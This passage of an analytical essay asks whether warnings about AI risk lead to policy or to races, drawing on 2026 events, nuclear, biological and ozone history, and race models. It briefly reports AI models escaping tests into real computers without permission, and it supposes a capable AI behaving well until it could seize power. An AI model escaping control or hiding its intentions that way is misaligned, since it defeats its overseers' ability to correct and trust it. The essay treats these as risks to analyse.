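Many people doubt that any campaign can make voters care about a disaster they have never seen. They expect voters to start caring after a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe. In The Argument's discussion of its poll, Lakshya Jain, its director of political data, compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority.

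The comparison supports the idea that opinion can shift suddenly, but abortion had advantages as a political issue. Millions of women lost a right they had taken for granted, everybody knew who had made the decision, and voters could punish one party for it at the next election. Abortion-rights groups had also spent decades preparing for such a decision. If an AI system crashed a power grid for a weekend, people would argue about whether to blame a software fault, a foreign government or the electricity company.

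For an event to produce policy that reduces existential risk, at least five things have to happen:

1. Enough people notice it.
2. They blame the AI system, and don't treat it as just another crime or accident.
3. They take it as a sign of worse to come, and not as a fault that engineers have now fixed.
4. Somebody has a suitable remedy ready.
5. The people in charge choose that remedy over speeding up to stay ahead of a rival.

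Nobody has measured these probabilities. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, an alarming event would lead to good policy only 17% of the time. If advance work by advocates raised each chance to 85%, that would rise to 44%. So someone who expects a warning shot to be decisive has a strong reason to brief officials and draft laws beforehand, as Segerie and Leicht both recommend.

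The events of 2026 met some of these conditions but not all.

| Event | Who noticed | Did an AI system act on its own? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Mainly security experts and policymakers | No, a company described what its model could do | Restricted release and an executive order |
| Models break out of tests, summer | The industry and the press | Yes | Companies paused some tests and added safeguards |
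| Coxon resigns, September | More than 100 million people | No, an insider described the danger | Senate bills, and bipartisan talks that had stalled by the end of the month |

The escapes from testing came closest to what safety researchers had warned about, because AI systems got into real computers without permission. Yet Coxon's resignation letter seems to have attracted more attention. The escapes apparently did little visible damage, and the companies could describe them as problems they had found and were fixing. People may also find it easier to respond to a frightened person than to a technical report. The letter may have had more effect because the escapes had made its warning believable, so we can't tell how much effect either would have had alone.

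Mythos produced a government response with the least public alarm of the three. It affected something officials already wanted to protect, and the obvious remedy was to find and repair the weaknesses in important software. This suggests that the fourth condition, a ready remedy, can matter more than the size of the audience.

The fifth condition is the hardest to predict. Since more Americans fear human misuse of AI than fear autonomous AI, they might take a serious attack as proof that dangerous people have the technology. If the attackers were Chinese, many officials would conclude that the United States needed better AI as soon as possible. A warning shot could then start the race predicted by people who fear that alarm will come late.

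There may also be no warning shot in time. A weak AI system that tries to seize power will probably fail in public, which would be a useful warning. A much more capable one might behave well until it was likely to succeed, and the first clear evidence of the danger would come too late. Waiting for an accident therefore relies on dangerous systems making visible mistakes before they are capable enough to succeed, and on somebody interpreting those mistakes correctly.

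### What 2027 could show

The results so far count against the simplest version of the awareness view, which holds that governments will act once most people are worried. By September most people were worried, but Congress was not close to a vote. Segerie's version is about officials and their advisers, so polls of the general public can't test it.

A fair test of the awareness view needs a prediction. The view would gain support if, by the end of 2027, a major government adopted a binding rule aimed at loss of control, such as requiring models to pass independent tests before release. The rule would have to impose real costs on companies, and its early supporters would have to include many officials who had changed their minds after learning about the risk. The evidence would be stronger if no disaster had come first, because a law passed after a disaster would fit the warning-shot view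 just as well.

The view would lose support if most members of Congress could explain how people might lose control of AI and many said publicly that they believed it, but no binding measure to prevent this reached a vote in either chamber. That would suggest that the obstacle is the drawbacks of acting, distrust of China or the president's opposition. A law on data centres, jobs or chatbots for children would not be evidence for or against the view, however popular it was, since legislators could pass it without believing that AI threatens humanity.

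Failure to pass a law would be weaker evidence about the awareness view than success. Suppose someone gives the view a 50% chance of being right, and expects a binding law by the end of 2027 with 40% probability if it is right and 10% if it is wrong. A law by then would raise their confidence in the view to 80%, while the absence of one would lower it only to 40%.

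## What happened when other dangers were recognised early or late

Congress's response to AI may take years to judge, but the outcomes of several earlier scares are known. People who fear a race cite the atomic bomb, while those who hope for restraint cite the biologists who paused genetic engineering in 1974. These and other cases differ in how early someone saw the danger, whether they expected a weapon or an accident, and whether they feared a rival.

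### Szilard's attempts at secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons about 12 years before anyone built one. In 1933 he realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, the process would multiply and give off enormous energy. He patented the idea of a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the methods he was then considering. Szilard predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late.

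In December 1938, chemists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, asked the physicist Enrico Fermi to keep further work quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" According to Szilard's later account, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means people may die.

Fermi reluctantly agreed to wait, and by the end of March 1939 Szilard and his friends had a practical plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing the papers. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did Niels Bohr and a competing group in Washington.

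Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused because they believed in open science and feared that somebody else would publish first, leaving them without money to develop nuclear power. The request also came from two refugees with little standing, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. Szilard had written in February that a cable might follow, and when weeks passed without one, the French assumed he had given up. An inaccurate American news release then made them think the main result was already public. They replied that the plan was "very reasonable" but too late.

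On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the paper may have prompted Soviet physicists to do the same. Weart thinks Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success". But Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that after the discovery of fission, three physicists thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week. Even if Joliot had agreed, secrecy would probably have delayed the government programmes by months, not years.

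Secrecy may have achieved more in 1940. Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a reactor, and his department head persuaded him not to publish. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, so they gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Seeing Fermi's figure might have corrected their mistake, although Ord reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite that year and nobody who needed it seems to have noticed.

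The silence also revealed the American bomb project to Soviet scientists, who inferred it when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard also tried to alert the US government. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939) warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, though perhaps too heavy for aircraft, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help find money for experiments, partly from private donors. This was much less than the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, although people who worry about races often treat the letter as the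 start of that programme.

Roosevelt set up a committee that did very little. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years after the letter and $1.8 billion in the three years after that. In a study summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Katja Grace concluded that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

A British estimate had more effect. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. A physicist in Paris had earlier estimated 44 tons. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a plant costing $20 million could make ten bombs a year. The head of the American committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working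 on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. The two men pressed the US government to act.

An estimate that the bomb was affordable helped to produce a crash programme, after a general warning had produced only a committee. The estimate was far too low, as the American plants for uranium-235 cost more than 40 times as much. An accurate figure might have persuaded fewer people.

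### A race against a rival that had dropped out

American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists knew as much as he did. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped him win support for his own project.

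At about the same time, Germany decided not to give the bomb priority. *Are you really in a race?* lists three reasons: the work would take too long to affect the war, Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The first two would probably have been enough on their own. American physicists considered the same danger, calculated that it was extremely unlikely, and continued working on the bomb.

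The Allies discovered their mistake slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence thought the German programme was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any evidence pointed the other way. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

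Allied troops reached Strasbourg in November 1944. Germany had sent leading scientists to the university there, and American investigators found a large collection of their papers, HistoryNet reports. Late that month Samuel Goudsmit, the investigators' scientific head, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring, after Allied forces had seized the German laboratories and scientists.

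His caution was reasonable at first, because missing a real German bomb could have lost the war. But he demanded proof so strong that almost nothing short of Germany's defeat could have provided it.

### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, once the German threat had gone. *Rotblat Account*, his recollections, gives the reasons he heard for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some scientists hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. Richard Feynman, another physicist there, said decades later that he had forgotten to think about why he joined (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*).

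Officials had their own reasons for continuing to build the atomic bomb. In March 1945 Groves recorded a discussion with the undersecretary of war in which they agreed that defeating Germany would "remove the race element" but not the need to go ahead. He had just warned that backing away from using the bomb would damage the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its $2 billion. About half of that money was spent in 1944, while evidence against a German bomb was accumulating.

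The bomb still had a use in the war with Japan, so momentum alone does not explain all this. A military committee had discussed a Japanese fleet as the first target as early as May 1943, and Makhijani quotes a memo in which Groves wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan". But according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn’t Drop*, Groves later said Roosevelt had been willing in December 1944 to use the bomb on Germany if necessary.

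The Soviet Union was also replacing Germany as the rival. Rotblat heard Groves remark in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In April 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) gave the project's two aims as winning the war sooner and making the United States safer by keeping its lead in atomic weapons. Fear of Germany had helped to start the project, but by 1945 the project could continue without it.

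Some of the scientists tried to prevent the next race. In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and Churchill angrily refused. In June 1945 Szilard and six colleagues in Chicago warned in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make international control harder. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, perhaps one or two years sooner than it could have without its spies.

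*Are you really in a race?* argues that the mistaken race plausibly brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. That may be an overestimate, because the Soviet Union or the United States might have started a large programme soon after the war anyway. But no other country was close to a bomb in 1945, so without the race, nuclear weapons would probably have arrived several years later.

The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. In the late 1950s its air force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about 40. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. In both cases, proof that the rival was not racing came after the money, factories and careers were in place. Evidence that China was not racing to build superintelligence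 would similarly be most useful before the United States committed to a crash programme.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists recognised the possible danger of joining DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA while the technique was still new. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment.

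By 1973 other researchers had made the technique much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from viruses that cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

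The pause in recombinant DNA research was easy to accept. It lasted about seven months, only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on the same public funders. An escaped organism would have threatened the researchers and their neighbours first. Little money was at stake yet, since Genentech, the first company set up to exploit the technique, was not founded until 1976.

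Szilard had also asked a small group of scientists early on for voluntary restraint. But once the French had published, Fermi saw no point in waiting, and Germany could read the results. A laboratory that broke the 1974 pause would have gained only a few months' lead over other biologists, whereas fission research could lead to a weapon that decided a war. The Asilomar organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting does not show that scientists could have held back a military programme.

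### Biological weapons

Meanwhile, the Soviet government was looking at genetic engineering as a source of weapons. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from one of its military sites and killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk.

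According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union expanded its programme partly because it believed that the United States was ahead in genetics and would cheat on the treaty. The post gives no evidence for this claim, but if it is true, the programme was another race against a rival that had stopped. The treaty had no inspections, so Soviet leaders could not check that the Americans had complied, and they could break the treaty themselves with little fear of getting caught.

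Although the United States and the Soviet Union faced the same rivalry, Soviet planners saw more use for biological weapons than American officials did. The Americans thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that developing them further would help poorer countries acquire a cheap means of mass killing.

Al-Qaeda apparently took an interest in chemical and biological weapons because of its enemies' warnings. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the group's military chief that they had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the message, which the journalist Alan Cullison found on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri may have been thinking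 of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people.

The wording is evidence that warnings can attract the wrong audience, but al-Qaeda also had other reasons for its interest. Bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and Harmouch (2026) traces the group's programmes to an ambition that began years before the 2001 attacks. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, thought the interest began when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The warnings may only have directed an existing ambition towards biological weapons.

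Cohen's warnings also made the weapons seem easier to make than they were. Al-Qaeda's programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and equipment, but in 1993 it sprayed Tokyo with a harmless anthrax strain used in vaccines. Cohen could have explained the danger to Americans without making an attack look so simple.

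### Ozone and air safety

Governments were very late to agree on a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Companies had sold CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, since the 1930s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world production continued. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later agreed to stop using them entirely, and every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

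The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Montreal Protocol during the Cold War, so rivalry does not always prevent agreement. CFCs had no important military use, a few large companies made most of them, and chemists were developing substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

Air safety improved similarly, with regulators often acting after a disaster. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created a single agency to control American airspace. Under international rules, accident investigators look for causes rather than someone to blame, and share what they learn. Competing airlines have good reason to cooperate, because a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them.

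While civil aviation was becoming safer, the United States was racing to build bombers. Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers. The United States expanded its fleet to more than 2,500, although the Soviet Union had only 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956. As with genetic engineering, people cooperated to prevent accidents but competed to build weapons based on the same technology.

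### Timing, military value or rivalry?

| Case | When people recognised the danger | What they feared | Who the rivals were | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 12 years before it worked | A weapon | Germany, then the Soviet Union | A crash programme, then an arms race |
| Recombinant DNA | As the technique was being developed | An accident | Other laboratories | A pause, then safety rules |
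| US biological weapons, 1969 | Decades after the first programmes | A weapon of little extra use | The Soviet Union | The US gave them up |
| Soviet biological weapons, after 1972 | Decades after the first programmes | A useful weapon | The United States | A secret build-up |
| Al-Qaeda's anthrax, 1999 | Decades after states had made such weapons | A cheap weapon | The United States and its allies | A small programme that failed |
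| CFCs | More than 40 years after their invention | Gradual harm to everyone | Competing companies and countries | A treaty |
| Civil aviation | Largely after crashes | Accidents | Competing airlines | Shared safety rules |

Timing does not explain these outcomes well. Szilard and Berg both recognised a danger early, but Szilard's case ended in an arms race and Berg's in restraint. Late recognition led to a treaty on CFCs but did not stop the Soviet Union from building up its biological weapons.

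Rivalry alone does not explain the outcomes any better, because every case involved rivals of some kind. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when the United States gave up biological weapons and when both countries joined the ozone treaty.

Perceived military value fits the cases best. Leaders pursued technologies they thought would give them an important advantage over an enemy, and accepted limits on those they thought would not. But every case of high military value in the table also involved a feared enemy, so we can't tell from these cases whether military value alone would start a race. How easily a technology could be given up may also explain part of the pattern. Chemists could replace CFCs, but nothing else could do what Compton thought a German atomic bomb would do.

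Lateness still mattered, because it could leave the people who had to agree to stop with more to lose. Szilard's plan reached the French after they had begun to publish, and the evidence about Germany reached Washington after the Manhattan Project had become enormous. With ozone, though, the delay gave scientists time to find a visible hole, which made the danger harder to dismiss.

AI has both military uses and the potential for catastrophic accidents, so a split like the one in genetics and aviation is plausible. Governments might agree on how to test commercial models while their armed forces compete to build more capable ones in secret. Such an agreement would do little to reassure anyone who thinks a military AI system could escape control.

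### How little a few chosen cases can prove

With so few cases, a convincing pattern can easily arise by chance. Suppose a historian considers 20 features of the seven cases in the table, such as the number of countries involved or the cost of the technology, and that each feature is present or absent at random. Each feature has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all seven outcomes or being their exact opposite. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 27%.

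The cases are also the ones people remember. Historians have little to write about when scientists quietly avoid a danger or when a warning turns out to be false. The lessons also depend on which cases are chosen. RAND, a research organisation, compared AI with nuclear technology, genetic engineering, the internet and encryption, and judged none of them a perfect match. *Are you really in a race?* mainly collects races that rested on mistakes, though it acknowledges that intelligence agencies also make the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. The United States, for example, expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four.

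Several of the cases are also connected, so counting them as independent tests exaggerates how much evidence there is. The Cold War shaped at least three of them, and the United States could do without biological weapons partly because it had nuclear ones.

A fair sample would choose cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out. Researchers could list every technology that scientists warned in print, between 1900 and 2000, might cause mass harm, including the false alarms. One group would use only documents from the time to record how early each warning came, what military value leaders saw in the technology and which rivals they feared. A second group, who had not seen those records, would judge whether a race or restraint followed.

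The sample would have to be large. Suppose races followed 60% of the time when leaders saw high military value and 30% of the time when they did not. Researchers would need about 42 cases of each kind to detect that difference reliably, and history may not contain 84 sufficiently separate cases.

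## What models of races say about warnings and information

There are too few separate historical cases to settle when a warning starts a race, so economists and philosophers have built mathematical models. They fix the prize, the danger and what each side knows, then work out what self-interested players would do. A model can't show that governments or companies behave this way, but it can show which beliefs would have to change for racing to stop being the best choice.

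### A race between two players

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide once whether to race to build a powerful AI or to wait. The prize is worth 100. If both race or both wait, they share it equally, and if only one races, it gets the whole prize. Each country that races adds p to the probability of a catastrophe, in which each country would lose 400. The table shows A's expected payoff.

| | B waits | B races |
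|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50 | −400p |
| A races | 100 − 400p | 50 − 800p |

If B waits, racing gives A an extra 50 from the prize and costs it 400p. If B races, racing again gains A 50 and costs it 400p. So whatever B does, A should race when:

50 > 400p, or p < 12.5%

Above 12.5%, A does better by waiting, even if B races. B faces the same choice.

The danger is greatest just below the threshold. At a p of 10%, both countries race and each expects to lose 30, although each would have gained 50 if both had waited. If a warning raises both countries' estimates of p from 2% to 10%, they worry much more but still race. They stop racing if their estimates rise further to 15%.

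If the countries disagree, with A putting p at 5% and B at 20%, A races and B waits. B expects to lose 80 by waiting, but 110 if it races too. Raising B's estimate to 40% would not change what either country does, while raising A's to 13% would stop the race. The outcome depends on what A, the sceptic, believes, and we could not tell from a poll showing a rise in average alarm whether A's estimate had risen.

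The threshold also depends on what the countries believe about the prize, because it equals half the prize divided by the cost of a catastrophe. If a warning doubles both countries' estimate of p from 10% to 20% but also convinces them that the prize is worth 200, the threshold rises to 25% and they keep racing. This example illustrates the informal worry that people who hear warnings about AI may learn more about its power than about its danger.

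The result also depends on how the risks combine. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p whether one country races or both do. If B races, A has no reason to hold back, however high p is. When p is 20%, there are two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither country would gain by changing its choice alone. If both wait, each gains 50, and if both race, each loses 30. Believing in the danger is no longer enough to make A wait, because A must also believe that B will wait.

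### Is AI an arms race?

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argued in Time that year that AI development is not clearly an arms race. Grace wrote that a country in an ordinary arms race can always get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, so hurrying could be a mistake even for someone entirely selfish. Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint, reasoning that someone else might sprint anyway and would be less careful.

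Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the fact that companies and countries are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. She compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure inside. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so seeing a neighbour hurry is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse. Grace thinks the distinction matters because developers use the race to justify imposing risks on everyone else and to dismiss attempts at coordination.

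In the two-player example, this is the claim that nobody has shown p to be below the threshold. The argument works best against someone who thinks the risk is high and insists on racing anyway. It does little to persuade a leader who sincerely believes the risk is 5%. Grace does not try to estimate the risk.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) instead questions how much a country gains by winning. In its payoff table, a country that races alone gets 3 units, the same as if both held back, while the country left behind gets nothing. The payoff for racing alone is no higher because a country gains a decisive advantage only if it keeps control of its own AI, and racing makes that less likely. Under these assumptions, a country has no reason to race for gain, but it still has reason to race if it fears being left behind.

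However, racing can be the best choice for each player even when it is a bad bet for everyone, as happens when p is 10%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that, above a certain market size, companies also race to build AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value. Showing that AGI is a bad bet therefore doesn't show that the companies have misjudged their own interests.

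In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries, one of which may be ahead, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If leaders think losing control of AI would do little harm compared with losing the race, closely matched countries race. If they think it would do far more harm, both countries pause. Between these extremes, in some cases both pause only if they trust each other, and in others the country that is ahead pauses while the other races to overtake it.

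The outcome in this model depends on the cost that leaders perceive, which Roussel and colleagues argue is rising. Their evidence includes open letters from scientists and public opinion polls, which reveal little about what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban on superintelligence.

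### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A country or company may know the danger perfectly well and still not know how strong its rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied what happens when it finds out. In their model:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
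- If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity, e, runs from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, the safety levels are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

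- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose μ / 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x / (1 + e).
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses the gap between them divided by e.

The last rule comes from the leader's need to discourage the runner-up from overtaking. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the leader's safety level is s. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least 0.3 lower, so winning is worth at most s − 0.3 to it. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The two values are equal when s is 0.3 / e, and if the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would try to overtake. With complete enmity (e = 1), the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

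Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Whether secrecy or disclosure is safer depends on the other numbers. When teams keep their capabilities secret, weak teams take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are strong.

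Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to complete ignorance in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. Frontier companies now publish test scores for their models, so the last two columns are more relevant.

The information in the model is about the teams' strength, so this finding is a reason to be careful about publishing evidence that a race is close. It is sometimes taken as a reason to keep quiet about AI risk as well. But every team in the model knows from the start exactly how much risk it takes by cutting corners, so the model gives no reason to avoid explaining how an AI system could escape control.

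### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins, even if it leads by a hair. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it to a model of two states. Their article grew out of a 2022 draft called *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In the new model:

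chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is a state's score minus its rival's, and m measures how decisive the race is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20.

When m is low, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so both states stay careful. Revealing capabilities then leads states that discover they are far apart to compete less, and states that discover they are close to cut back on safety. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, openness was more dangerous than secrecy only when m was above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. So the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* about publishing capabilities depends heavily on the paper's assumption that the leader always wins.

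Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to matter less early in a race, when nobody knows which method will work, than near the end. If they are right, companies and governments can reveal their capabilities more safely early on. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could increase the danger, because states cut more corners when they think a small lead will win. A warning that superintelligence is two years away and needs only more chips could have this effect, even if it also persuades people that the danger is real.

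In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level count too, which fits AI better because several companies now release powerful models within months of one another. This change raised the danger, because losers tend to be weaker and take more risks, and each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

Nobody has measured m for AI. The article illustrates its predictions with four historical cases, including the missile race of the 1950s, but one case for each combination of secrecy and closeness is too few to show that the model predicts well.

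### Warnings that rivals doubt

The models so far leave out a company that learns something alarming and decides whether to tell its competitors. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies this choice. Two competing labs each have a private system that gives early evidence of danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The model has two main results:

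- The labs can fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap (hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after conditions have changed). Each lab sets the level of risk at which it would act too high, because it fears losing its place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to bring joint action.
- A lab that discloses evidence selectively, to make a warning look more severe, can undermine trust in all the evidence the labs share. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence for itself.

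Suspicion can defeat a warning, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this version of the two-player race, p is 20% if the danger is severe and 5% if it is mild. A rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is severe. An honest lab would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were severe and 10% of the time if it were mild. After a warning, a rival that trusts the lab puts the chance of severe danger at 67%. Its average estimate of p becomes 15%, so it waits.

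Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab would have issued the warning whatever its tests had found. The same warning then raises the rival's estimate of the chance of severe danger only to 29% and its average estimate of p only to 9%, so the rival races.

This suspicion exists in practice. After Anthropic warned in April 2026 about what its Mythos model could do, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". An outside tester with nothing to gain from slowing OpenAI might have been more persuasive. If credibility depends on whether rivals can check a warning themselves, there is also a trade-off. The rivals best able to repeat a frontier company's tests are those with similar models, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a close rival makes an open race dangerous.

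### Warnings that rivals believe

A rival that fully believes a warning may still speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can prove it has found a dangerous capability. Tests find such capabilities more often in advanced systems, so the proof is also evidence that the lab is ahead.

In Ding's numerical example, a competitor that has heard nothing thinks there is a 22% chance that the lab is advanced and expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up. Proof of the danger makes speeding up look riskier, but it also raises the competitor's estimate of that chance to 70%. If the lab had to publish every such finding, the competitor would now expect to gain 1 by speeding up.

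When warnings are voluntary, advanced labs stay silent more often because they have more to lose if a competitor catches up. Competitors know this, so they don't respond to every warning. Whether a warning helps depends on how often they do. In the example, a public warning lets defenders cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, for instance by repairing vulnerable software, while a competitor that speeds up adds 4 points. If x is the chance that the competitor speeds up, then:

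change in accident risk = 4x − 3 percentage points

A warning reduces the risk as long as x is below 75%. With a moderate outside reward for warning, x is 61%, so warnings help slightly. With a large reward, more advanced labs issue warnings, competitors always respond, and warnings do harm. Adding a confidential channel to defenders reduces x to 8%, because advanced labs can use it to report a danger without alerting competitors.

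If a lab's only motive is to prevent an accident that would also hurt itself, its voluntary warnings always reduce the risk on balance, because it would not otherwise issue a warning that speeds up a competitor. But publicity can also reward a company for warning people, and then its warnings may not reduce the risk.

There is little evidence that safety warnings speed up rivals. Ding finds that public records can't establish whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI has reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but that was a response to news of progress.

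### Watching a rival slow down

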